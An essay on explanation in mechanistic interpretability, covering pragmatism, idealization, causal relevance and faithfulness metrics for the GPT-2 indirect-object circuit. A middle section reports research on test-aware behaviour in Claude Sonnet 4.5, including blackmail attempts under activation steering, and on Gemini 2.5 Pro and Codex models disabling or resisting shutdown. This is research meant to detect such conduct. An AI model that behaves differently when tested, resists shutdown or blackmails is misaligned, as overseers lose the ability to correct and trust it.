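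The indirect-object circuit gives a person some of this skill. Someone who knows it could predict that a second mention of "Mary" would cause more errors, but would have trouble predicting that the network would still usually favour the right name. To measure how much the circuit helps with these predictions, researchers would also have to test people who had never seen it.

Páez thinks people can understand something through an account that isn't strictly true. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel positions so that passengers can follow it, but it has to get the lines, stations and intersections right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly speaking false, to understand why a bridge collapsed. Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that whether a representation is true enough depends on its purpose.

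Páez applies this to simplified models of complicated AI systems. Such a model should fit the original well, come with clear information about its limits, and be comprehensible to its intended users. What counts as comprehensible depends on the user, since doctors and parole officers who use AI systems shouldn't have to become computer scientists. Páez complains that AI researchers often build explanations for themselves, and that few studies have tested which formats other people find easy. In one that did, decision tables worked better than decision trees and lists of rules, but the participants were 51 graduate business students and the examples were very simple.

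His main argument for giving up on strict truth is weaker. He claims that nobody can give a true causal explanation of a particular decision by a deep neural network, because nobody can trace the decision to particular paths through its layers. He also mentions the randomness in training and evaluating these networks. But randomness in training doesn't stop anyone from examining the finished network, and Wang and colleagues did trace part of GPT-2 small's answer to particular heads and the routes between them. A better reason to tolerate some inaccuracy is that an exactly true explanation, such as a complete trace of a network's computation, can be useless to the person who needs it.

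Páez doesn't accept every account that people find useful. Many popular methods change parts of an input and record how the output changes, without looking inside the system. He says that anyone who settles for this gives up, to some extent, on explaining why the system does what it does. The patterns these methods find may hold in past data and fail in new data. If the system makes a harmful decision, its past accuracy also won't help determine who is responsible. Páez is less strict about truth than the realists, but he agrees with them that an explanation should be about how the system works. He also disagrees with another pragmatist, van Fraassen, whose theory of explanation he thinks lacks any objectivity.

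### Success on practical tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, or nearly so. It now chooses problems it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uses whatever methods solve them. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

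Part of the reason was that AI models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers previously could only speculate about, such as acting differently when they recognise a test. The team was also disappointed with the progress of reverse engineering. Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret, and sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. Current models also produce long chains of written reasoning and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than the choice of one word.

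The team had also learned from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For months it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations using only a few features at a time. The numbers improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the method to be useful, or what reducing it somewhat further would make possible. The researchers say they learned far more when they tried using the autoencoders for particular tasks.

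They now recommend that each project have a "North Star", a goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI, and a "proxy task", which researchers can test on today's models. The proxy is needed because the North Star usually concerns future models, so researchers can rarely work on it directly. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would make the researchers more confident that they had moved closer to the North Star.

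The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but it often recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

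A proxy task can also test understanding. The Google DeepMind team counts any falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis as a proxy task, provided that understanding the phenomenon serves the North Star. The team wants these predictions to be about more than interpretability concepts. For example, a feature that appears to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence on its own. The evidence is better if changing the activations in that direction changes the model's behavior.

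In one of the team's own investigations, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They investigated no further because they had the explanation they needed. That explanation answers a clear question and supports a correct prediction without describing anything inside the network. If usefulness is what makes an account explanatory, circuit accounts have to be judged against explanations like this one.

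The indirect-object circuit would probably do poorly in that competition. The team considers GPT-2 small so artificial and different from current models that studying it can easily reveal quirks that don't generalise. It doesn't rule out such projects, but it wants a more convincing case for their North Star and proxy task.

### A research strategy

The DeepMind team's proposal is a strategy for choosing and checking research, and it doesn't by itself imply a theory of explanation. Someone who thinks explanations must describe the real mechanism could adopt the whole strategy, because a successful prediction is evidence that an account is true.

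In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda treats truth and usefulness as separate qualities and wants insights that have both. He values objective tasks because researchers easily fool themselves about what is true. He also wants those tasks to track an overarching goal (a "North Star") because a true insight might be useless.

The team defines interpretability as understanding or explaining a model's behaviour, and puts other uses of activations and weights in a different category. By that definition, the team's most prominent success, its work on Sonnet 4.5, was not interpretability, because the researchers used the model's activations mainly to control it rather than to explain its behaviour.

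The researchers also think partial understanding works so well partly because of the networks themselves. They suspect that a network has some clear structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the messy part. If they are right, a simple account can be useful because it describes something real, which is close to the realist view.

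### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting any closer to the goal. The DeepMind team raises this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. A lie detector that only flags cases where a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a test set and miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to look for ways their proxies could fail, test on different kinds of input, and replace any proxy that no longer tracks the North Star.

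This advice is sensible, but it leaves out how researchers would notice. If the North Star concerns models that don't exist yet, nobody can compare success at the proxy with success at the goal. The work on Sonnet 4.5 shows how hard this can be even with a current model. Some changes to its activations stopped it from mentioning that it was being tested and led it to attempt blackmail, while several others stopped the mentions without leading to blackmail. Counting only the mentions would have made all of these changes look equally successful. The blackmail rate isn't a safe measure either, because a change that increases blackmail may have added a tendency to misbehave instead of removing the model's awareness of the test. The DeepMind team considers that explanation unlikely, but agrees that researchers need to check for it.

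Another criticism is that practical goals discourage the research that leads to the deepest understanding. A commenter on the team's post argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest, incremental work. The Sonnet 4.5 example weakens the team's case, since the work began when someone wondered what would happen if the model treated its situation as real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group responsible, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

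In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object that the pragmatic strategy doesn't supply the evidence it needs. Success at a proxy is informative only if it would carry over to other conditions. To show that it would, researchers have to rule out other explanations of what is happening inside the network that fit success at the proxy but would lead to failure at the real goal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give examples of methods that worked until conditions changed, including edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. They want researchers to state which assumptions would guarantee that a finding generalises, so that others can check those assumptions before relying on the finding.

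The DeepMind team can answer part of this objection. It had predicted that classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features would perform better out of distribution, but its tests showed that they mostly did not. The proxy task exposed the weakness that Joshi and colleagues describe. Their guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data, and they acknowledge that whether these assumptions hold when a model is in use is a practical question. Even so, tests find only the failures that researchers think to test for, and stated assumptions can help researchers decide where to look.

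Pragmatists can also reply that reliable prediction under changed conditions is itself a very demanding use. People may want an account to predict what a network will do with unfamiliar sentences, after ablations and after further training. An account that gets the mechanism badly wrong will probably fail at least one of these tests. The explanation of Gemini's behaviour looks limited by this standard, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave shutdown priority.

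People using a circuit account must be able to make predictions with it themselves, a skill that de Regt and Páez emphasise. Accurate prediction alone isn't enough, because an exact copy of a network would predict its behaviour perfectly and explain nothing. With this requirement added, a pragmatist who asks for enough uses will reject most of the accounts that a realist would reject. But if two circuit accounts contradict each other and still support all the same predictions and changes to the network, only the pragmatist can say that both explain equally well.

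## The case that a circuit may be wrong in detail and still answer to the network

Researchers often include statements in circuit accounts that they know are wrong in detail, and people still learn from these accounts. Realists and pragmatists both have trouble with such accounts. On a middle position, which details matter depends on people's purposes, but whether the account gets those details right depends on the network.

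Choosing to ask why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" rather than "John" determines which heads are worth describing, but not whether the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues found that they do by swapping activations, an experiment that could have shown otherwise.

Most of the ideas behind this position come from philosophers of physics, biology and economics, where scientists routinely describe systems in ways they know to be false.

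### Omission and falsehood

A description that leaves something out can still be true. "The Name Mover Heads copy a name to the output" doesn't mention the MLPs, so it can be true even if the MLPs also contribute to the output. An idealization, by contrast, gives the system a property it doesn't have, as when a physicist treats a surface as frictionless.

The indirect-object account omits the MLPs. It also overstates how firmly the Name Mover Heads attend to the correct name, and it assigns a single role to the Backup Name Mover Heads, although they behave differently from one another.

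Listing the 26 heads in a circuit leaves out the other heads without saying anything false about them, but testing the list by ablation misrepresents them. Wang and colleagues ran a version of GPT-2 small in which every head outside the circuit produced the same average output whatever names were in the sentence. The real GPT-2 small doesn't work like that, so the ablated network is an idealized model of it.

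Omissions can mislead too, because readers tend to assume that whatever an explanation leaves out doesn't matter much. The evidence about the MLPs doesn't support that assumption.

### Why scientists use falsehoods

Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), complains that thirty years of work had brought philosophers no closer to agreeing on what idealization is or what justifies it. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that there are three kinds, each with its own justification:

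- **Galilean idealization:** scientists distort a system to make a problem manageable, and expect to remove the distortion when their methods improve.
- **Minimalist idealization:** scientists keep only the factors that matter most to the phenomenon.
- **Multiple-models idealization:** scientists use several models with incompatible assumptions, because no single model serves all their purposes.

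A circuit is mainly a minimalist idealization, since researchers keep the attention heads that make a difference and freeze the others. Treating whole heads as the parts looks more like a Galilean idealization, because researchers use heads for convenience, as they are easy to find, and many would give them up for better units.

Strevens, in *Depth*, defends a strict version of minimalism. His example is Boyle's law, which says that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume. The standard explanation falsely assumes that gas molecules are infinitely small, never collide and exert no long-range forces on each other. Strevens argues that the distorted factors are not difference-makers. Collisions affect the path of every molecule, but the gas would obey the law with or without them. The false assumptions are also informative, because by setting a factor to zero, scientists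 indicate that its real value doesn't matter. The model's implications about the factors that do make a difference must still be true.

*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a simple test of whether an idealization is harmless in this way, which is to replace it with the correct assumption and see whether the model's predictions change much.

Elgin, from whom Páez borrows the phrase "true enough", is more permissive. She argues that understanding can't require strict truth because, as *Understanding Realism* reports, some of the best achievements of science depend on idealizations. She calls the good ones "felicitous falsehoods", meaning inaccurate representations that still work because they draw attention to features the real system shares. The ideal gas, for example, is a fiction, but it shows how pressure depends on volume in real gases.

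Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, thinks scientists look for causal patterns, which are regularities in how causes produce their effects across a range of cases. Such patterns can have exceptions. Scientists choose which pattern to look for based on their interests, and they use idealization to set aside whatever obscures it, including real causes that belong to other patterns. "The network suppresses a repeated name" is a good candidate for a causal pattern in GPT-2 small. It holds for ordinary sentences but fails when both names occur twice. For Potochnik, these exceptions wouldn't stop it from explaining the ordinary cases.

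Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, say that philosophers writing on idealizations disagree about what they are but agree that their value for understanding doesn't depend only on accuracy. That is a fair summary of Elgin and Potochnik, but other philosophers disagree. *Idealizations and Understanding* (2019) argues that the false parts of an idealization are only convenient and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. On this view, "the Name Mover Heads attend to Mary" is easier to remember than a table of attention values, but people learn only the true part, that these heads give Mary most of their attention.

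The view that a circuit account's falsehoods are not part of its explanation seems right about labels. It is less obviously right about ablation, since Wang and colleagues had to build an inaccurate version of GPT-2 small to learn that most heads could stay frozen. But what they learned was true of the real network, so even here the inaccuracy is more like a tool than part of the explanation. Both sides can accept that the account has to get something right about the network.

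### When further detail stops mattering

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, gives the most precise account of when people may ignore details. He starts from the idea that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Many causal claims pass this test, and some explain better than others.

His main example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet target, the scarlet colour did cause the pecking, since a blue target would not have. But "red" is a better description of the cause than "scarlet", because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Woodward calls this virtue proportionality. Among true causal claims about the same effect, we should prefer those that more fully show what the effect depends on, without implying dependencies that don't exist.

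Franklin-Hall objected to an earlier version of this idea. She imagined describing the target with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at one and not the other, so the variable matches the pecking perfectly, but it leaves out every other colour. Woodward's revised version deals with this by comparing variables, and "red or not red" does better because it covers every colour. Circuit researchers can make the same mistake by swapping in activations from a single kind of alternative sentence. They then learn how the network behaves on only two kinds of input and may describe the result too narrowly or too broadly.

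Franklin-Hall also worried that proportionality would favour lumping unrelated causes together. Tickling the pigeon makes it peck too, so the cause could be described as "a red target or tickling". Woodward answers that colour and tickling are separate variables because an experimenter can change each independently. Someone who merges them can no longer say what would happen if only one changed.

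The short recipe for the indirect-object task has this fault. It mentions one signal, which name to avoid, where Wang and colleagues found two that they could reverse separately. Their formula for the score difference, 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*, gives these results:

| Position signal | Name signal | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.30 |
| Original | Reversed | 1.32 |
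| Reversed | Original | −1.32 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.30 |

Someone who knows only the recipe can predict the first and last rows but not the middle two. In an ordinary sentence, the two signals agree, so the recipe loses little by merging them to explain why the network prefers Mary.

Woodward's other idea, conditional irrelevance, explains why coarse descriptions are possible at all. Let E be the effect we want to explain, X a few coarse variables and Y a large number of fine ones. Changes in X affect E, and so do changes in Y. But Y is irrelevant conditional on X if, once X has a fixed value, further changes in Y make no difference:

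E(x, y) = E(x, y′) for all y and y′ compatible with x

For the pigeon, X is whether the target is red and Y is its exact shade. For a gas, X includes temperature and volume, and Y is the position and momentum of every molecule. Given the temperature and volume, the pressure doesn't depend on which molecule is where.

Complete irrelevance of this kind is uncommon. Even the gas only comes close, because a few very unusual arrangements of molecules would behave differently. Woodward therefore allows weaker versions, in which the fine details are irrelevant for almost all of their values, or for the values likely to occur.

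He claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse than the fine one would be, provided that the details really are irrelevant, and that people can actually produce it. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory that governs electrons, which presumably implies superconductivity. The explanation came when Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer showed what superconductivity depends on. Similarly, the complete trace of a network's computation doesn't show its readers what the network's behavior depends on.

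People want coarse variables because of their own limitations, but those limitations don't guarantee that any such variables exist. Woodward quotes the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who use "model chaos" to describe a world in which you would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to predict what it does. In our world, we can predict what a bulldozer does without modelling its quarks. Whether a given trained network has coarse variables like temperature is an open empirical question, and it could have them for one behaviour but not another.

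### Replacing a head with its average

Circuit researchers freeze a head at its average output when they think it can be left out of the circuit. By Woodward's standard, this is harmless if the head's variation makes no difference to what is being explained, given what the circuit's own heads are doing, and misleading if it does.

Whether a circuit can leave out a head depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose a network's score difference between the right and wrong names is r + c, where c comes from one head and r from everything else. If c is 2 for every sentence, replacing the head's output with its average changes nothing. The head can therefore be left out when explaining why the network does better on some sentences than on others. But an explanation of why the network favours the right name so strongly would be incomplete without it, because the head supplies two points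 of the difference.

Now suppose r is always 0.5, and c is +1 for half the sentences and −1 for the rest. The average of c is 0, so freezing the head leaves the average score difference at 0.5. But the original network's score difference is 1.5 on half the sentences and −0.5 on the others, so it gets half of them wrong. With the head frozen, it gets every sentence right. A researcher who looked only at the average would call the head irrelevant, although it causes all of the network's mistakes.

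In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues fixed the heads outside the circuit at their average outputs over sentences with the same grammar and different names. This suits the question of how the network chooses between Mary and John, because the grammar is the same whichever name is the answer. It doesn't suit the question of why the network predicts a name at all, rather than "it" or "the". Heads outside the circuit may help to recognise that the sentence needs a person, and their averages would keep that information. The stripped-down network could therefore still predict names even though the account doesn't explain why.

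With the circuit intact, freezing the other heads lowered the average score difference only a little. Those heads are therefore fairly close to irrelevant to how the network normally chooses Mary, unless larger effects in opposite directions cancelled out, as they do in the made-up network. But Wang and colleagues searched for cases where the other heads matter a great deal, and found that they do once certain parts of the circuit are missing. An account of what damage would do to the network therefore has to include them.

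Scientists in other fields often cannot replace an idealization with the whole truth. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think philosophers have set the standard for de-idealization too high, and argue from examples in physics that scientists can justify an idealization without fully reversing it. An ablation is easy to reverse fully, because a researcher can restore the head's real activation and run the network on the sentence again. But rerunning the network cannot restore what the verbal part of a circuit account, such as "copies names", leaves out. Someone has to write a fuller description and test that as well.

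### Is more detail always better?

Critics have accused mechanists of thinking that every added detail improves an explanation. On that view, a circuit account would be a poor substitute for the full trace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding this view and points out that he has always allowed omitting details for good practical reasons.

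Craver and Kaplan go further than that reply, which makes omission seem like a concession to human weakness. In a 2020 paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, they argue that an explanation is complete when it includes everything relevant, which is much less than everything about the mechanism. What is relevant depends on the contrast being explained, such as why the network predicts Mary rather than John. Other things being equal, adding relevant detail makes an explanation better, and adding irrelevant detail doesn't. Details of how a head treats commas add nothing if they have no effect on the choice of name. An account of how the Induction Heads' pointer works would improve the explanation.

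But if an explanation must include everything relevant, it may become enormous again. The S-Inhibition Heads are relevant, and each consists of thousands of weights, many of which affect its output and so may be relevant too. Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance could avoid this problem. Once we know the signal that a head sends, its weights may make no further difference to the choice of name. The explanation could then stop at the signal, but only if a short description of the signal captures everything that later heads respond to. Wang and colleagues' two-variable formula comes close for the S-Inhibition Heads, but nobody has such a description for the Induction Heads.

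### More than one way to divide a network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one correct set of parts, though interpretability researchers often write as if it did. They call this the assumption of the "One True Decomposition". They discuss feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder that is allowed more features finds several fine-grained ones in place of a coarse one. Researchers usually count this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues reply that it is a defect only if there is a single right list of features.

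Like Rabiza, Williams and colleagues treat mechanisms as nested. In a brain, ion channels open and close to make a neuron fire, which is one step in a larger mechanism. Neither level is more real, and which one matters most depends on what the researchers want. The same goes for a neural network, which researchers might want to control, check for deception or test on new inputs. Williams and colleagues conclude that people should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it mirrors the network's one real structure.

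A bad choice of parts will still lead to predictions and interventions that fail, even though this view sounds like pragmatism. So even if there are several right ways to divide a network, many others can be wrong.

The biological comparison is less reassuring when two sets of parts overlap but neither contains the other. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so descriptions of the two fit together. In artificial networks, however, features are usually spread over many neurons, and one neuron contributes to many features. Williams and colleagues recommend combining models whose parts overlap in this way, but they say little about what to do if the models disagree.

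Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe work that seems to count against them. When researchers judged sparse autoencoders by the total length of their descriptions, rather than by how few features were active at once, unwanted feature splitting went away and a single explanation came out best. So part of the problem was the measure. But the explanation is unique only relative to description length, a measure that people had to choose first.

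### Virtues of a good explanation

If people's purposes and the network's workings both matter, it would help to know which qualities of an explanation belong to which. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have drawn up the fullest list for interpretability. They take it from four sources in the philosophy of science:

- A Bayesian approach, which asks what makes an explanation more probable.
- Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, namely accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.
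- The work of Karl Popper and David Deutsch, who want explanations that evidence could refute and that nobody can easily adjust to escape refutation.
- Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's account, in which scientists explain by appealing to general laws.

Several of the virtues have mathematical definitions. Write P(x | E) for the probability that explanation E gives to an observation x. The accuracy of E is the probability it gives to all the data that researchers used to build it, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data. Co-explanation measures how much better E predicts the observations together than it does one at a time:

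co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, x₂, …) / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …) ], with every probability calculated on the assumption that E is true

Suppose, under an explanation, the network is equally likely to have learned a rule that gets two sentences right or a rule that gets both wrong. Each right answer then has a probability of 1/2. The probability of getting both right is also 1/2, rather than the 1/4 it would be if the answers were independent. The co-explanation is therefore log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit. The explanation connects the two sentences by attributing both answers to one rule.

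As a first approximation, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase log(accuracy) − complexity. Suppose someone adds a special clause to the indirect-object recipe for sentences in which both names occur twice. If the clause takes 10 bits to state and improves the fit to the data by only 4, the total falls by 6 and the clause isn't worth adding. However, an explanation could meet this condition even if dozens of rival versions did almost as well, and people would hardly call that hard to vary.

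Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide explanatory virtues into empirical ones, which depend on data, and theoretical ones, which don't. For the middle position, a more useful question is what determines whether an explanation has a given virtue.

| Virtue | Meaning | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the data used to build the explanation | The network |
| Fruitfulness | Fits new data | The network |
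| Co-explanation | Predicts observations better together than separately | The network |
| Precision | Rules out most possible results in advance | The explanation's own content |
| Falsifiability | Makes clear predictions that could fail | The explanation's own content |
| Consistency | Contains no contradictions | The explanation's own content |
| Hard to vary | No small edit improves the balance of fit and complexity | The network, given a measure of complexity |
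| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about networks | This network and many others |
| Prior probability | Is plausible given background theory | What people already accept |
| Simplicity | Has few parts, a short description or a short program behind it | What people count as a part and what they already know |

Precision, falsifiability and consistency belong with the virtues that we judge against the network, because an experiment cannot refute a vague or contradictory account. The virtues in the last two rows depend much more on the people who receive the explanation.

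Simplicity is the hardest to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three ways to measure it, which can rank explanations differently. One can count an explanation's parts, measure its description in bits, or find the shortest program that would generate it. Counting parts is the least reliable because people can choose what to count. Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, is a much smaller share of GPT-2 small if you count each head separately at each word position. The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. The phrase "induction head" is enough for someone in the field, but anyone else would need several sentences of explanation.

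Ayonrinde and Jaburi would object to this sorting. They define a virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, and count simplicity as one of the most important. They believe that networks that generalise well have compressed what they learned. If so, a short description may well be more likely to be true of those networks. But this can't hold for every kind of simplicity, because the kinds conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that nobody has settled on the right measure for interpretability.

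By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards, the full trace fails on simplicity and co-explanation. Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and predicts the network's behaviour from a typical member, is simple and testable but does not identify causes. Sparse autoencoders make testable predictions, but some of their features barely affect what the network does, so researchers could alter those features without any test detecting it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's performance.

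Circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability, because researchers test them by intervening. But they do badly on co-explanation and lawfulness, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain or how two circuits are related. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a network's features to naming beetle species without learning how they evolved. Induction heads are a partial exception, since networks reuse them for many tasks, though the heads don't always do the same job.

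### Does usefulness come in by the back door?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers weight the explanatory virtues according to their goals, and they count usefulness on practical tasks as part of fruitfulness. Craver and Kaplan make relevance depend on a contrast, which someone has to choose. A pragmatist could reasonably say that all these writers have conceded the argument, since they let an account explain only relative to what someone wants to know.

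To say that a component is irrelevant to the network's behaviour, a researcher has to specify the contrast, the sentences, the kind of intervention and the largest difference that can be ignored. The researcher chooses these, but the network then determines whether the component is irrelevant. On Wang and colleagues' sentences, freezing the heads outside the circuit changes the average score difference by 0.46. Someone who tolerates a change of 0.5 will accept the circuit and someone who tolerates only 0.3 will reject it, without their disagreeing about any fact. Woodward says similarly of his own view that people's limitations affect which explanations they can choose from, but whether the omitted details are irrelevant depends on the world.

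Usefulness in this sense does little to weaken the position. A false claim about a relevant detail is still false even if it helps someone, which a pragmatist who judges accounts only by their results can't say. Researchers do weaken the position when they choose the contrast or the tolerance after seeing the results, because with enough freedom to adjust these, they can make almost any circuit pass. The smaller indirect-object circuit, without the Backup and Negative heads, has a better average score than the 26-head circuit. But it is the worse account for someone who wants to know what happens after damage to the Name Mover Heads, because it leaves out the heads that take over. Choosing either circuit is defensible if the researcher states the question first.

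The position can also give grounds to reject explanations that people use. *SIDEs* (2024) applies the minimalist view of idealization to two popular kinds of explanation for AI decisions. One kind ranks the features of an input by importance, and the other describes a changed input that would have led to a different decision. The paper finds that idealization failure is common in both. It adds that an idealization needs norms about where people may use it, so a distortion that is acceptable for one use can be deceptive in another.

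A more serious problem is that the position assumes we can separate the details that matter from those that don't. *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models can't be divided this way. Their idealizations distort the difference-makers themselves, and scientists accept the distortion because it lets them apply mathematical techniques they couldn't otherwise use. Strevens would have to deny that such models explain, whereas Elgin and Potochnik wouldn't.

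Researchers can check a circuit account piece by piece more easily than most models in physics, because they can restore any frozen head and see what changes. They can't do this with the decision to treat heads as the parts, which affects every claim in the account at once. If heads are the wrong units, "the Name Mover Heads copy names" isn't a true statement about something relevant with a few false details around it. Researchers can then test only whether the account as a whole predicts what the network does under new interventions, and a realist and a demanding pragmatist would run the same experiments to find out.

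## Whether ablation tests show that a circuit is faithful

Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit at 87% by ablating the heads outside it. The meaning of such a figure depends on which formula researchers choose, what they put in place of the ablated activations, and which sentences they average over.

### Calculating the score

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, normalise the score so that they can compare circuits for different tasks. They pair each input with a corrupted version for which the original answer is no longer right. For the sentence about Mary and John, they change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", so that the network has little reason to prefer either Mary or John. They then run the network on the original sentence while giving every connection outside the circuit the activation it had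 on the corrupted one. The formula is:

faithfulness score = (circuit − corrupted baseline) / (full network − corrupted baseline)

Each term is an average of the same measurement, such as the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The corrupted baseline is the full network's result on the corrupted inputs. A circuit that matches the full network gets 1, and one that only matches the corrupted baseline gets 0.

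Suppose the full network's average is 4 and the corrupted baseline is 1. A circuit with an average of 3.4 scores (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8, and one with an average of 4.6 scores 1.2. The higher score isn't better, because a circuit is meant to reproduce the network's behaviour and both averages differ from the network's by 0.6. A score above 1 often means that the circuit leaves out components that make the full network less likely to give the right answer.

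The baseline matters more for some tasks than for others. On the indirect-object task, Hanna and colleagues measured 3.80 for GPT-2 small on ordinary sentences and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so subtracting the baseline changes the score very little. When they tested whether the network continues phrases like "The nurse said that" with the stereotypical pronoun, the two values were 0.88 and −3.22. A circuit at −1.17 would score 0.5 on this task, even though it still favours the opposite pronoun. If the full network's result is close to the baseline, the formula divides by nearly zero and the score is meaningless. CircuitKIT, a toolkit that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, marks such scores as invalid.

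Because the formula uses averages, errors can cancel out here too. In this invented case with two sentences, a negative number means that the wrong name wins:

| | Sentence A | Sentence B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Circuit | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit gets a perfect score of 1, even though it is only half as confident as the network about sentence A and gives the opposite answer to sentence B. Scoring each sentence separately gives 0.5 and −1, which average to −0.25.

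### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set two further requirements for a circuit. F(X) is the average score difference when only the components in X are left running, C is the circuit, and M is the whole network.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same set K of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the network. The two should be affected in the same way:

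|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every K in C

If a network has three heads that can each copy the name unaided, a circuit with only one of them could have a faithfulness score of 1. But removing that head would make the circuit fail while the network still worked using the other two, so the circuit isn't complete. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million possible sets K of heads to remove, which is too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues found their gap of 3.09 by searching for sets whose removal affects the circuit and the network very differently.

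A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary components. For every component v, there must be some set K of the others such that removing v as well makes a real difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large for some K

The set K is needed because of components like the Backup Name Mover Heads. Removing one of them from an intact circuit may change very little, but removing it can have a large effect once the regular Name Mover Heads are gone.

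Hanna and colleagues warn that a faithful circuit may be incomplete because it lacks components that make the right answer less likely. A discovery method that keeps only helpful components will miss these, so Hanna and colleagues select connections by the size of their effect, whether positive or negative.

### What replaces the missing parts

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling ablation test different things. Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, which removes everything it contributes, including what it contributes to every sentence alike. This tests whether the rest of the network works without the component. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference sentences. This keeps what is constant across those sentences and removes what varies, so it tests whether the variation matters. Resampling ablation uses the component's activation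 on another input, which tests whether the network depends on what the component computed from this particular input. The component really does produce the resampled activation on some input, whereas an average may be one that no sentence produces. But the resampled activation can carry information that conflicts with the rest of the computation.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the type of ablation can change which connections a circuit needs. Their example is a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses a direct connection from the input only to get each character's position, which is the same for every input of that length. Replacing the connection's activations with zeros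 destroys the position information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing them with activations from another input, known as resampling, preserves that information, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one and concluded that three automated methods based on resampling had failed to recover it fully. Miller and colleagues found that all three methods perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling requires.

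Miller and colleagues conclude that the prompts alone don't determine which circuit is best. They would use mean ablation to study how GPT-2 small outputs one name rather than another, but zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes it output a name at all.

### Overlap, method and statistics

In 2024, researchers often judged an automated method by how much its circuits overlapped with circuits that people had found by hand. Edge attribution patching was popular because it avoids the slow process of testing all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small one at a time. It estimates the effect of swapping a connection's activation by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the loss, a measure of the network's error. The estimate fails where the loss is flat. Hanna and colleagues improved it with a method called EAP-IG, which averages the slope at five points between the corrupted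 and original inputs.

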